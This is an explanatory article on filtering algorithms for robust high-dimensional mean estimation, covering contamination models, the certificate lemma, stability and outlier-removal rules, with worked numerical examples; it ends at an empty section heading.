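# Filtering algorithms for robust high-dimensional estimation: how outlier removal works and what it costs

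## What is adversarial data corruption, and why do simple estimators fail in high dimensions?

Robust estimation aims to learn some feature of a population, most often its mean, when a small fraction ε of the samples come from somewhere else and may take any value. In one dimension, the median is an old and easy solution. In high dimensions, where each sample is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, the methods available before 2016 either had errors that grew with the number of dimensions or needed computing time that grew exponentially with it. Filtering algorithms, or filters, are one way to avoid both problems. A filter computes a direction in which the data vary too much, removes or down-weights the points responsible, and repeats until no such direction remains.

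Bad data of this kind arise both by accident and by design. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) cites biological datasets, where natural outliers are common, and data poisoning, where an attacker plants fake examples to degrade a machine-learning model. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) adds pooled medical studies whose subpopulations differ.

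### The task and its notation

The data are n samples, each a vector of d numbers, from a distribution D with unknown mean μ. An estimator turns the samples into a guess at μ, and its error is the Euclidean distance from that guess to μ. If every sample is clean and the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the sample mean has an error of order √(d/n), and no estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor. ("Of order" hides constant factors here and below.) For d = 100 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.1.

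The covariance matrix Σ describes how the data spread. It is a d × d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates off it. Suppose d = 2, both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5, so they tend to rise and fall together. The variance in the direction of a unit vector v is the variance of the points after they are projected onto the line along v, and it equals vᵀΣv. In the example, the variance is 1.5 in the direction (1, 1)/√2, where both coordinates rise together, and 0.5 in the direction (1, −1)/√2, where one rises as the other falls. The operator norm of a covariance matrix is the largest variance in any direction, which is 1.5 here.

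Two assumptions about the clean data recur throughout the subject. Bounded covariance means that the variance in every direction is at most some constant. Identity covariance is the stronger assumption that the variance in every direction equals 1, as it does for the standard Gaussian, the running example below.

Some problems also assume sparsity. A vector is k-sparse if at most k of its d coordinates are non-zero, so (0, 3, 0, 0, −1) is 2-sparse. Sparsity matters most when d exceeds the sample size n, because estimating a mean with 20 non-zero coordinates out of 10,000 takes far fewer samples than estimating an arbitrary one.

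### Two models of contamination

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed what is now called the Huber contamination model. Each sample comes from D with probability 1 − ε and from a noise distribution N with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)D + εN. An adversary, an imagined opponent who represents the worst case, chooses N. In the model as *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes it, the adversary may base this choice on D and the algorithm, but must make it before any data exist and can only add bad points.

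The strong contamination model gives the adversary much more freedom. After n clean samples are drawn from D, the adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary points. The resulting set is called ε-corrupted, and the estimator receives it with no indication of which points are new. The untouched samples are the inliers and the adversary's points are the outliers. Few real sources of error are this damaging, but a guarantee that holds against the strong adversary also covers milder ones.

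Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, prove this by showing that an adversary who sees the data can imitate one who does not. To imitate Huber's model, the adversary replaces each clean sample, independently with probability ε, with a fresh draw from N. The result has exactly the distribution of Huber's mixture. The number of replacements is now random and will sometimes exceed εn. The same is true of Huber's model, where, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, only the expected number of corruptions equals εn. The 2016 paper therefore lets the strong adversary's budget vary in the same way, and notes that it stays below 2εn with high probability once n is large compared with 1/ε.

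The weaker adversary cannot imitate the strong one. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives two reasons. The strong adversary sees the actual samples before acting, and it can remove good points as well as add bad ones. Deleting the largest 5 per cent of values from a large one-dimensional standard Gaussian sample lowers the mean by about 0.11, yet none of the remaining values looks unusual. So under strong contamination even the inliers are no longer a fair sample from D. The adversary can also use deletions to help hide outliers. Outliers far out in some direction raise the variance in that direction, and removing the most extreme inliers in the same direction partly offsets the increase.

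How much this extra power hurts the statistician depends on the task. For estimating the mean of a Gaussian, the best achievable error rates under adversarial and Huber contamination differ by at most a logarithmic factor, according to *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019). *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) likewise finds comparable sample requirements, after a slight rescaling of ε, for deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. But for testing a hypothesis about a high-dimensional mean, *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* shows sharp separations between adversaries who see the data and those who do not. Since filters are mainly used for estimation, designing them for the strong model seems to sacrifice little accuracy.

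### The sample mean and pruning by distance

The sample mean of corrupted data equals (1 − ε) times the mean of the inliers plus ε times the mean of the outliers. If the inliers' mean is close to μ, the outliers shift the sample mean by ε times the distance between their own mean and μ, which can be arbitrarily large. Among 1,000 samples, a single point a million units away moves the mean by 1,000. Maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting a model, has the same problem, because for Gaussian data with identity covariance the maximum likelihood estimate of μ is the sample mean.

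A natural fix is to discard every point that lies too far from the bulk of the data, measured for instance from the median of each coordinate. This removes the point a million units away, but the cutoff is hard to choose. For a standard Gaussian, the squared distance of a sample from μ is a sum of d squared coordinate differences, each of which averages 1, so a typical inlier lies about √d from the mean. That distance is 10 when d = 100 and 100 when d = 10,000. The standard deviation of the distances is about 0.7 however large d becomes, so nearly all inliers sit in a thin shell around μ, with hardly any near the centre. A cutoff noticeably below √d would delete most of the good data, so the cutoff has to be somewhat above √d, and any outlier at distance √d remains in the data.

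The adversary can place all εn outliers at distance √d from μ in the same direction. Each outlier is at an ordinary distance from μ, but together they shift the sample mean by ε√d. With ε = 0.05, the shift is 0.5 in 100 dimensions and 5 in 10,000 dimensions, whereas the unavoidable error for Gaussian data is only of order ε in any dimension. Collecting more data reduces the sampling error √(d/n) but not the shift.

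Pruning is still useful because it limits the error to order ε√d, whereas the error of the plain mean can be arbitrarily large. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, use it as a preliminary step to confine the remaining outliers to a ball of radius of order √d.

### Medians, coordinate by coordinate and geometric

In one dimension, the median solves the problem. If an adversary puts 5 per cent of the points far to the right of a standard Gaussian, the median moves to the value t at which 0.95 × Φ(t) = 0.5, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below t. This gives t ≈ 0.066, however far to the right the outliers lie. Kamath states the general guarantee, an error of order 1/√n + ε under strong contamination, which is the best possible up to constants.

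The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. Each coordinate is off by at most order ε, which is enough if only the largest single-coordinate error matters. But every coordinate can be off at once, and the Euclidean error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the adversary puts every outlier at μ + (1, 1, …, 1). These points are exactly √d from μ, so they pass the pruning test. They also fall on the same side of the median in every coordinate. Each coordinate moves by 0.066, so the total error is 0.066 × √d, which is 0.66 for d = 100 and 6.6 for d = 10,000. On this dataset, the coordinate-wise median does slightly worse than the pruned mean.

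Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, prove that this growth with dimension is a real defect of the coordinate-wise median. They also show that the median keeps the clean-data error rate of √(d/n) with at most about √n outliers, whereas the best estimators keep it with up to about √(nd). With a million samples in 100 dimensions, those limits are roughly 1,000 outliers for the median and 10,000 for the best estimators.

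The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples. Computers can find it quickly even in high dimensions, and no single distant point can move it far, but its error is still of order ε√d. At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards the samples add up to zero. Lai and colleagues consider Gaussian inliers with variance 0 along one axis and variance 1 along all the others, and place the outliers together very far out along that axis. Each outlier's unit vector then points along the axis. If the median is a distance t along the axis from the inlier mean, a typical inlier is still about √d away in the other directions, so only about t/√d of its unit vector points back along the axis. The contributions balance when (1 − ε)t/√d ≈ ε, which gives t ≈ ε√d/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05, this is about 0.53 in 100 dimensions and 5.3 in 10,000. The zero variance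 only simplifies the calculation, and Diakonikolas and Kane give the same order of error for Gaussians with identity covariance.

### The Tukey median

An accurate generalisation of the median does exist. John Tukey's idea was to measure how deep a point lies inside a dataset. For a point θ and a direction v, count the fraction of samples x with v·x ≤ v·θ, that is, the samples on one side of a flat boundary through θ. The Tukey depth of θ is the smallest such fraction over all directions v:

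depth(θ) = min over unit vectors v of (1/n) × #{i : v·Xᵢ ≤ v·θ}

In one dimension there are only two directions, left and right. Among the points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the value 3 has depth 3/5 and the value 100 has depth 1/5. The Tukey median is the deepest point, which in one dimension is the usual median.

If n is large enough to ignore sampling error, the error of the deepest point can be bounded independently of the dimension d. In clean Gaussian data, the true mean μ has depth 1/2, and a point at distance t from μ has depth Φ(−t). Replacing a fraction ε of the samples changes each of the counted fractions, and therefore every depth, by at most ε. In the corrupted data, μ therefore still has depth at least 1/2 − ε, and so does the deepest point. That point must then have depth at least 1/2 − 2ε in the clean data. With ε = 0.05, this means Φ(−t) ≥ 0.4, so t is at most about 0.25, whether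 d is 100 or 10,000.

Chen and colleagues make this precise for Huber's model. For ε below 1/5, the squared error of the Tukey median is on the order of the larger of d/n and ε², and no estimator can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Kamath gives the matching guarantee under strong contamination.

The Tukey median is hard to compute in high dimensions. Its definition involves infinitely many directions, and outliers may lie in any of them. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an equally accurate estimator that checks only a finite grid of directions, but the number of directions needed is exponential in the dimension d, and for d = 100, 2ᵈ is already more than 10³⁰. A polynomial-time algorithm for the exact Tukey median is unlikely to exist, because computing it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can find it for every dataset in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Distributionally Robust Optimization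 and Robust Statistics* (2024) traces this result to Johnson and Preparata in 1978 and Bernholt in 2006. Approximate heuristics exist, but Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018) report that their quality degrades badly as the dimension grows. In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) point to a multivariate trimmed mean that also reaches the optimal error rate but has no known polynomial-time implementation.

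### From Huber and Tukey to 2016

Robust statistics began with papers by Tukey in 1960 and Huber in 1964. Huber, working in one dimension, replaced the squared error that the sample mean minimises with a different loss function, and judged an estimator by its worst variance over all contaminations of a given size. Tukey introduced his notion of depth in 1975. Over the next decades statisticians found many estimators that tolerate a constant fraction of outliers in any dimension, but the good ones were hard to compute. Huber complained about this in a 1997 retrospective. He wrote that a practical method should handle medium-sized regression problems, "with a 2000 by 50 matrix or so", which seemed to rule out all the recent proposals.

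However, the NP-hardness result applies to arbitrary sets of points, while in the estimation problem most of the points come from a well-behaved distribution. An algorithm that uses this fact only has to estimate μ accurately when the inliers are, say, Gaussian, and doesn't have to find the exact Tukey median of every dataset. Some of the ingredients for such an algorithm existed by 2009. That year, Klivans, Long and Servedio used the directions of largest variance to detect outliers in a classification problem, with errors that grew logarithmically with dimension, and Brubaker gave an algorithm for separating clusters of Gaussian data in the presence of adversarial noise.

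Two independent papers closed the gap in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart gave the first polynomial-time estimators whose error does not depend on the dimension, apart from the usual sampling term. For a Gaussian with identity covariance, the corruption adds an error of order ε√log(1/ε). One of their two methods was the filter, and the other used convex programming. Lai and colleagues alternated a crude outlier removal with a projection onto the half of the directions in which the data vary most. They obtained an error of order ε√log d in a setting where each sample is adversarial with probability ε. Constants aside, at ε = 0.05 the error ε√log(1/ε) is about 0.09 in every dimension, while ε√log d is about 0.11 for d = 100 and 0.15 for d = 10,000, where ε√d would be 5.

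Lai and colleagues also reported that their Matlab code took at most a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions. That is 25 times the size of the matrix Huber thought out of reach, although he had regression in mind rather than means.

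## How can outliers be detected when no single point looks wrong?

Outliers that survive pruning can move the mean far only if many of them lie in roughly the same direction. If their directions were random, they would mostly cancel out. Diakonikolas and Kane call this harmful alignment a "conspiracy" of outliers. An algorithm can therefore search for a direction in which many points are far out together, without having to determine whether each point is genuine. The variance in such a direction is unusually large, and a computer can find the direction quickly.

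### From a shift in the mean to excess variance

Suppose the outliers, a fraction ε of the data, move the sample mean by δ along a unit vector v, while the mean of the inliers is still μ. The outliers have a weight of only ε in the sample mean, so on average they must lie δ/ε away from μ along v. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so their mean squared distance along v is at least (δ/ε)². As they make up a fraction ε of the data, they add about

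ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance along v. (The variance is a spread around the sample mean, which has itself moved, so the exact amount for outliers in a single spot is δ²/ε − δ².)

With ε = 0.05, shifting the mean by 0.5 requires outliers 10 units away, which add about 5 to a variance that should be 1. A shift of 0.1 requires outliers 2 units away and adds about 0.2. A shift of 0.02 adds only 0.008, which is hard to distinguish from sampling noise, but an error of 0.02 hardly matters. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* bases its algorithms on this calculation.

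The algorithm isn't given v in advance, so it has to find it. The Tukey median is hard to compute because it requires searching every direction, but the direction of largest variance is much easier to find. It is the top eigenvector of Σ, a vector that Σ stretches without turning, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue. The power method approximates this direction by repeatedly multiplying a random starting vector by Σ, which stretches the vector most along the top eigenvector. For a fixed relative accuracy, this takes on the order of nd log d operations, according to the University of Washington lecture notes *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025).

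### An example in 100 dimensions

Let the inliers be Gaussian with identity covariance in d = 100 dimensions, and let the sample be large enough to ignore sampling error. The adversary picks 5 per cent of the points at random and moves them all to μ + 10v.

Pruning cannot catch these outliers. The average squared distance from the sample mean is 99.75, against 100 for clean data, so the corrupted data are slightly more compact. Examining each point along its own direction doesn't help either, because every inlier x is about 10 standard deviations from μ along the line joining it to μ. But an inlier is practically alone on its line and adds only about 100/n to the variance there, while the outliers share one line, so their contributions to the variance add up.

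The outliers shift the mean by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. To find the variance, split the covariance of the whole dataset into the spread within each group and the spread between the groups:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_in + εΣ_out + ε(1 − ε)(m_in − m_out)(m_in − m_out)ᵀ

Here m_in and m_out are the means of the inliers and outliers, and Σ_in and Σ_out are their covariances. Along v, the inliers' variance contributes 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The outliers all coincide, so their variance contributes 0. The gap of 10 between the two means contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75. The total variance along v is therefore 5.70, compared with 0.95 in every direction perpendicular to v.

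The power method finds v quickly here because each multiplication by Σ stretches the component along v six times as much as the rest (5.70/0.95 = 6). A random unit starting vector in 100 dimensions has a component of about 0.1 along v. After three multiplications, that component is about 22 times as long as the rest of the vector.

In 10,000 dimensions, outliers at μ + 100v don't look wrong individually, but they raise the variance along v to about 476. Higher dimensions thus allow more damage and also make it easier to detect.

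### Stability

So far the inliers have had mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. A strong adversary who chooses which inliers to delete can change both. The analysis therefore needs a condition on the clean data, called stability, that rules out large changes whichever points the adversary deletes.

Take ε between 0 and 1/2 and δ ≥ ε. A finite set S is (ε, δ)-stable with respect to μ if every subset S′ that keeps at least a 1 − ε share of S satisfies two conditions for every unit vector v:

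1. The average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is between −δ and δ.
2. The average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ is between 1 − δ²/ε and 1 + δ²/ε.

The first condition keeps the mean of S′ within δ of μ. The second keeps the second moment of S′, the average squared distance from μ along v, close to the true value of 1. Here δ is a tolerance for clean data rather than a shift caused by outliers, but the two limits are related for the same reason as before. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the mean by δ, those points contribute about δ²/ε to the second moment.

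For a standard Gaussian, deleting the top 5 per cent of values in one direction moves the mean in that direction by about 0.109. Deleting the 5 per cent farthest from the mean instead lowers the second moment from 1 to about 0.76. With δ = 0.11, the definition allows a change of 0.11 in the mean and 0.11²/0.05 = 0.242 in the second moment, so both changes are just within the limits. A standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, so in the large-sample limit the data are (0.05, 0.11)-stable in any number of dimensions. Finite samples need a slightly larger δ and enough points, and the number required grows with d.

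The definition mentions a variance of 1, but it also covers inliers whose covariance is only bounded. If δ = 2√ε, then δ²/ε = 4, and the second condition only requires a second moment below 5. Checking every subset is then unnecessary. If the whole set has mean μ and a second moment of at most C along v, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any εn points contribute at most √(Cε) to the mean, so deleting them moves it by at most √(Cε)/(1 − ε). Deleting them can raise the second moment by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε).

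Even a clean sample from a bounded-covariance distribution may not be stable. Suppose the distribution returns an enormous vector with probability 1/n. A sample of n points then has a good chance of containing one, and that point alone can ruin both averages. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020) prove in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* that, with high probability, a large enough sample still contains a stable subset with nearly all the points. The analysis can treat the few remaining points as extra outliers, which makes ε somewhat larger.

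### The certificate lemma

Stability turns the earlier calculation into a guarantee. Let S be an (ε, δ)-stable set with ε ≤ 1/3, and let T be the dataset after the adversary replaces at most an ε fraction of the points in S. If the top eigenvalue of the covariance of T is at most 1 + λ, for some λ ≥ 0, then the mean of T is within a constant times (δ + √(ελ)) of μ.

Diakonikolas and Kane's proof needs only the formula that split the covariance in the example. Let A be the set of surviving inliers, with mean a, and B the set of outliers, with mean b. If the adversary replaced fewer points than allowed, we move some inliers into B so that A contains exactly a 1 − ε fraction of the data. Let D be the distance between a and b, and let u be the unit vector from a towards b.

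1. The variance of T along u is at most 1 + λ. The outliers' own spread cannot be negative, so dropping it from the formula gives 1 + λ ≥ (1 − ε) × (variance of A along u) + ε(1 − ε)D².
2. A is a subset of S with a 1 − ε share of its points, so stability applies to it no matter which inliers the adversary deleted. Its second moment about μ along u is at least 1 − δ²/ε. Its variance about its own mean is lower than that by at most δ².
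3. Substitute this into the first step. Since δ ≥ ε, the quantity ε is at most δ²/ε, and rearranging gives ε(1 − ε)D² ≤ λ + 2δ²/ε.
4. The mean of T is a + ε(b − a), and a is within δ of μ. The error is therefore at most δ + εD, which is at most δ + √((ελ + 2δ²)/(1 − ε)).

For ε ≤ 1/3, the last expression is below 2.8δ + 1.3√(ελ), which proves the lemma.

In the 100-dimensional example, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.11 and λ = 4.70. The formula in the last step gives a bound of 0.63, and the true error is 0.5. If an algorithm could reduce the top eigenvalue to 1, the bound would fall to 0.27.

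The bound stays above zero even when there is no excess variance because the adversary can delete inliers. Suppose it deletes the 5 per cent of inliers with the lowest values along v. The mean of the remaining inliers rises by 0.109, and their variance along v falls to 0.81. The adversary can then place all the outliers about 2.3 units above μ along v, which brings the total variance along v back to 1. No direction has excess variance, yet the sample mean is off by 0.22, not far below the bound of 0.27. If the adversary had deleted inliers at random, it could have placed the outliers only about 1 unit from μ before the variance exceeded 1, and the error would have been 0.05.

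The proof uses only the lower limit in the second stability condition, because the only danger is that the inliers vary less than expected, so that outliers can add variance without making the total unusually large. A filter also needs the upper limit, to distinguish variance caused by outliers from ordinary inlier variance.

*Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* describes this lemma, or a variant of it, as a key result in all known algorithms for robust mean estimation. The lemma is still in use, and Oliveira and colleagues work with a version for weighted points.

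### A certificate for bounded covariance

If the variance of the inliers is known only to be at most some constant C, an algorithm has no exact baseline to subtract. It can still bound the error, using the top eigenvalue itself instead of its excess over 1. The lecture notes in University of Washington's *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025) give explicit constants. Let m be the mean of the n clean points before corruption, and suppose their variance is at most C in every direction. After the adversary replaces εn of them, the new sample mean m̂ and covariance Σ̂ satisfy

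‖m̂ − m‖ ≤ (√(2Cε) + √(ε‖Σ̂‖)) / (1 − ε)

where ‖m̂ − m‖ is the distance between the two means and ‖Σ̂‖ is the top eigenvalue of Σ̂. Apart from the assumed values of C and ε, everything on the right comes from the corrupted data.

The proof bounds the shift Δ = m̂ − m. The clean points' deviations from m sum to zero, so Δ comes only from the added outliers and the deleted inliers, each an ε share of the data. Because the variance of the clean data is at most C, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the deleted inliers contribute at most √(Cε) along Δ. In the same way, the outliers' deviations from the new mean m̂ contribute at most √(ε‖Σ̂‖). Measuring those deviations from m instead adds ε‖Δ‖, and moving this term to the left side produces the division by 1 − ε. This argument gives √(Cε) for unweighted points. The notes have √(2Cε) because their proof is more general and lets points carry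 weights.

With C = 1, the bound for the 100-dimensional example is 0.89, compared with 0.63 from the stability version. Even if the top eigenvalue were 1, the two bounds would be 0.57 and 0.27. The first bound can never fall much below √ε, because inliers with bounded covariance may have almost no variance in some direction, and outliers can then account for all the variance that the covariance bound permits.

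For Gaussian data, *Stronger spectral signatures for Gaussian datasets* (University of Washington, 2025) subtracts the identity matrix I from Σ̂ to measure only departures from a variance of 1. This works because small groups of Gaussian points contribute little to the variance. If the variance is only known to be at most 1, the most extreme εn clean points in some direction may have an average squared deviation as large as 1/ε, which would account for all the variance in that direction. In a large Gaussian sample, this average is only of order log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, the average can reach 100 under the variance bound but is a modest multiple of 4.6 for Gaussian data. This difference is why filters achieve different error rates under the two assumptions.

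### Resilience, a condition on means alone

A weaker condition is enough if computing time doesn't matter. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) defines a set as (σ, ε)-resilient around μ if every subset that keeps at least a 1 − ε share of the points has its mean within σ of μ. This is the same as the first stability condition, with σ in place of δ, and it places no direct limit on variances. It can also be defined with distances other than Euclidean distance.

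When μ is the mean, resilience is equivalent to thin tails in every direction, meaning that the top ε share of values along any unit vector average at most σ(1 − ε)/ε above the mean. The top 5 per cent of a standard Gaussian average 2.06, which gives σ = 0.109, as before.

Resilience leads to a simple estimator. Suppose a corrupted dataset of n points contains a resilient set S of (1 − ε)n inliers. The estimator searches through all subsets of that size until it finds one, S′, that is also resilient around some centre, and outputs that centre. S and S′ share at least (1 − 2ε)n points. For ε = 0.05, the shared points make up at least about 94.7 per cent of each set, so if both sets are resilient to the loss of the other 5.3 per cent, the mean of the shared points is within σ of both centres. The estimate is therefore within 2σ of μ, the centre of S. The drawback is that there are about 10⁸⁵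 subsets to try when n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05.

The top eigenvalue cannot replace this search if resilience is all that is known. Suppose the inliers are Gaussian with variance 0 along v and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction, and ε = 0.01. They are resilient with σ ≈ 0.027, so the exhaustive search has an error of at most about 0.054. If the adversary places the outliers at μ + 10v, the mean shifts by 0.1, but the variance along v is 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 0.99, the same as in every other direction. The covariance matrix therefore looks like that of clean data with identity covariance. The exhaustive search still rejects the full dataset, because deleting the outliers would move its mean by 0.1. The second stability condition excludes this case by requiring the inliers to have variance close to 1 along v.

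The two conditions are related. A variance of at most σ₀² in every direction makes a set resilient, with σ of order σ₀√ε. Steinhardt and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the mean of every subset with at least half the points is within σ of μ, then some half of the points has a variance of at most 288σ² in every direction. An efficient algorithm can use this variance bound, but its known guarantee is weaker than what is possible in principle. According to *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, data whose subset means stay within δ of the true mean allow an error of order δ in principle, while the known efficient guarantee is of order δ/√ε, which is ten times larger at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

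Closing this gap may be impossible. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) observes that existing algorithms based on resilience have to determine whether a set of samples is resilient. It shows that doing this substantially better would contradict the small-set expansion hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about the difficulty of a graph problem. The result does not apply to data known to be stable, where the eigenvalue test is enough.

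### Outliers that remain in the data

A dataset that passes the eigenvalue test may still contain many outliers. Suppose the adversary in the 100-dimensional example places the 5 per cent of outliers 10 units from μ in random directions. Along any fixed direction, their average squared distance from μ is 100/100 = 1, the same as for the inliers. The covariance stays close to the identity and the mean close to μ. It may be impossible to tell these outliers from inliers, as Diakonikolas and Kane point out, but an algorithm that only estimates the mean just has to deal with the "consequential outliers", those that can move the estimate significantly.

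The test can also fail when the mean is accurate. If half the outliers are at μ + 10v and the other half at μ − 10v, the mean doesn't move, but the variance along v is 0.95 + 0.05 × 10² = 5.95. A small top eigenvalue therefore proves that the mean is accurate, but a large one shows only that there are outliers in that direction, which may be shifting the mean.

When the test fails, the algorithm has to find a better subset of the data, or a better set of weights. The surviving inliers are one good subset, since by stability their top eigenvalue is at most 1 + δ²/ε and their mean is within δ of μ. The algorithm cannot identify this subset, but other weightings also work. If ε < 1/6, any weights that add up to 1 and give no point more than 1/((1 − ε)n) differ from equal weights on the original clean data by at most 3ε in total variation, the share of weight that would have to move to turn one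 into the other. If the clean data are also (3ε, δ)-stable, the certificate lemma applies to every such weighting, so the algorithm can keep some outliers and lose some inliers as long as it ends with one whose top eigenvalue is small.

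## How does a filter decide which points to remove?

When the top eigenvalue is too large, the certificate lemma no longer guarantees an accurate mean, and the filter has to take weight away from some of the points. All filters do this in the same loop:

1. Compute the mean m and covariance matrix Σ̂ of the current points.
2. Find the top eigenvector v of Σ̂ and its eigenvalue L. (Sparse versions search only sparse directions.)
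3. If L is below a chosen threshold, stop and output m.
4. Otherwise, give each point x the score (v·(x − m))², its squared distance from the current mean along v.
5. Remove or down-weight points with high scores, and return to step 1.

The average score equals L, since both are the variance of the data along v. In the 100-dimensional example, 5 per cent of the points sit at μ + 10v, which shifts the mean by 0.5 along v. Each outlier is therefore 9.5 from the current mean along v and scores 9.5² = 90.25. An inlier scores 1.25 on average, 1 from its own variance and 0.25 from the shift in the mean. Weighted by group size, the outliers contribute 4.51 of the average score of 5.70, or 79 per cent, and the inliers contribute the other 1.19.

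Step 5 allows the most choice. The three usual rules are cutting off a tail, removing points at random, and gradually reducing the weights of points. They differ in what the user has to know about the inliers.

### Cutting the tail

If the inliers are Gaussian, the user knows roughly how many of them should lie beyond any given distance. A tail-cutting filter looks for a distance with too many points beyond it and removes all of those points.

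Diakonikolas and Kane's version assumes that, in any direction, at most a fraction e^(−t²/2) of the clean points lie farther than 2t + 2 from μ. This limit is looser than the true Gaussian tail, to allow for sampling noise. The filter searches for a t at which more than a fraction 4e^(−t²/2) of the current points lie farther from the current mean than 2t + 2 plus an allowance for the shift in that mean. Inliers can make up only about a quarter of the points beyond such a cutoff, so the cut removes mostly outliers. A suitable t always exists when the excess variance is large enough, because outliers within the limit at every distance could not produce that much variance.

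If t = 3 in the example and we allow 0.5 for the shift, the cutoff is 8.5. The filter removes points only if more than 4.4 per cent of all points lie beyond the cutoff. Here 5 per cent do, so it removes all the outliers and hardly any inliers in one round.

The method also works for tails heavier than Gaussian if the user knows what the tails look like and adjusts the limits to match. A variance bound of 1 guarantees only that at most 1/t² of the inliers lie farther than t from the mean. Outliers can stay within a constant multiple of this limit at every distance up to some R and still add variance that grows with log R. The variance is then too large, but there may be no distance at which to cut. Diakonikolas and Kane write that deterministic removal seems to fall short of the best error when the inliers are only assumed to have bounded covariance.

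### Removing points at random

A random filter removes points with probability proportional to their scores. If the outliers hold more than half of the total score, the filter removes more outliers than inliers on average, regardless of the shape of the tails. The user only needs to know a bound on the variance of the inliers, which sets the threshold in step 3.

Removing one point per round would be slow, so Diakonikolas and Kane remove each point with probability equal to its score divided by the largest score, which means the highest-scoring point is always removed. The filter can remove points independently, or it can draw a single random number between 0 and the largest score and remove every point that scores at least that much. A given point has the same chance of removal either way, but the single draw makes the outcome more variable. With independent removals, the probability of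 failure shrinks exponentially in the number of outliers.

The random filter's greater variability may be an advantage. Diakonikolas and Kane argue that the filter can do much worse than its guarantee only if it also has a corresponding chance of doing much better. They cite experiments on real datasets with planted outliers, in which random filters typically finished within a small constant number of rounds.

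### Reducing weights gradually

Chance plays no part in soft down-weighting, which Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, trace to a 2018 work by Steinhardt. Each point has a weight wᵢ, initially 1/n, and the filter computes weighted means and covariances. If τᵢ is the score of point i and τ_max is the largest score of any point with positive weight, the new weight is

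wᵢ′ = (1 − τᵢ/τ_max) wᵢ

The highest-scoring point loses all its weight, and a point with half the maximum score loses half its weight. The total weight a group loses is proportional to its weighted score, so the outliers lose more weight in total than the inliers in every round where they account for most of the weighted score. In the example, all the outliers tie for the highest score and lose all their weight in the first round, while the inliers lose about 1.4 per cent of theirs.

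The user again needs only a variance bound. This rule can be slow because an unfavourable dataset can force the filter to remove points almost one at a time. Diakonikolas and Kane report that it is somewhat slower in practice than random removal.

### Why the outliers hold most of the score

Random removal and soft down-weighting both depend on the outliers having more than half of the total score whenever L exceeds the threshold. This holds because the inliers' average score comes only from their variance along v, which the assumptions bound, and the squared distance between their mean and the current mean. By the certificate lemma, that distance is at most of order √(εL) when L is large, so its square is at most of order εL, a small part of L.

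University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) proves this for soft down-weighting. Let the n clean points have mean m₀ and variance at most 2 in every direction, and suppose the filter has so far removed at most 2ε of the total weight.

1. The weighted scores of all the points add up to L, because v is the top eigenvector.
2. The surviving inliers each have weight at most 1/n. Their part of the total is therefore no more than the average squared distance of all n clean points from the current mean along v. That average is at most 2 + ‖m₀ − m‖².
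3. The certificate for bounded covariance, with 2ε in place of ε, gives ‖m₀ − m‖ ≤ (2√(2ε) + √(2εL))/(1 − 2ε).
4. Squaring this shows that the inliers hold at most 2 + (8ε + 8ε√L + 2εL)/(1 − 2ε)².

For ε = 0.05, the last expression is about 2.49 + 0.49√L + 0.12L, which is less than L/2 once L exceeds 11. The outliers then account for the other half or more. According to the lecture notes, a threshold of 11 is enough for every ε up to 0.1, but their inequality justifies this threshold only up to about ε = 0.05 and requires one of about 75 at ε = 0.1.

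Whatever the threshold, the argument works only if ε < 0.134, because the term 2εL/(1 − 2ε)² must stay below L/2. This limit comes from the proof rather than from filtering itself. Hopkins and colleagues describe a variant that tolerates any ε below 1/2, which is the most any estimator can tolerate.

If the inlier variance is known to be close to 1, the filter can further reduce the inliers' share of the total score by scoring only the most extreme points. Diakonikolas and Kane keep the scores of the highest-scoring ε fraction of points and set the rest to zero. There are at most εn outliers, so the scores kept add up to at least as much as all the outliers' original scores. The inliers among the kept points make up at most an ε fraction of the clean data, and stability limits the contribution of so few clean points to the variance to about 2δ²/ε. For small enough ε and δ, the outliers therefore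 account for at least half of the remaining score whenever L exceeds 1 + 8δ²/ε. For Gaussian data, this threshold approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

### How many inliers are lost

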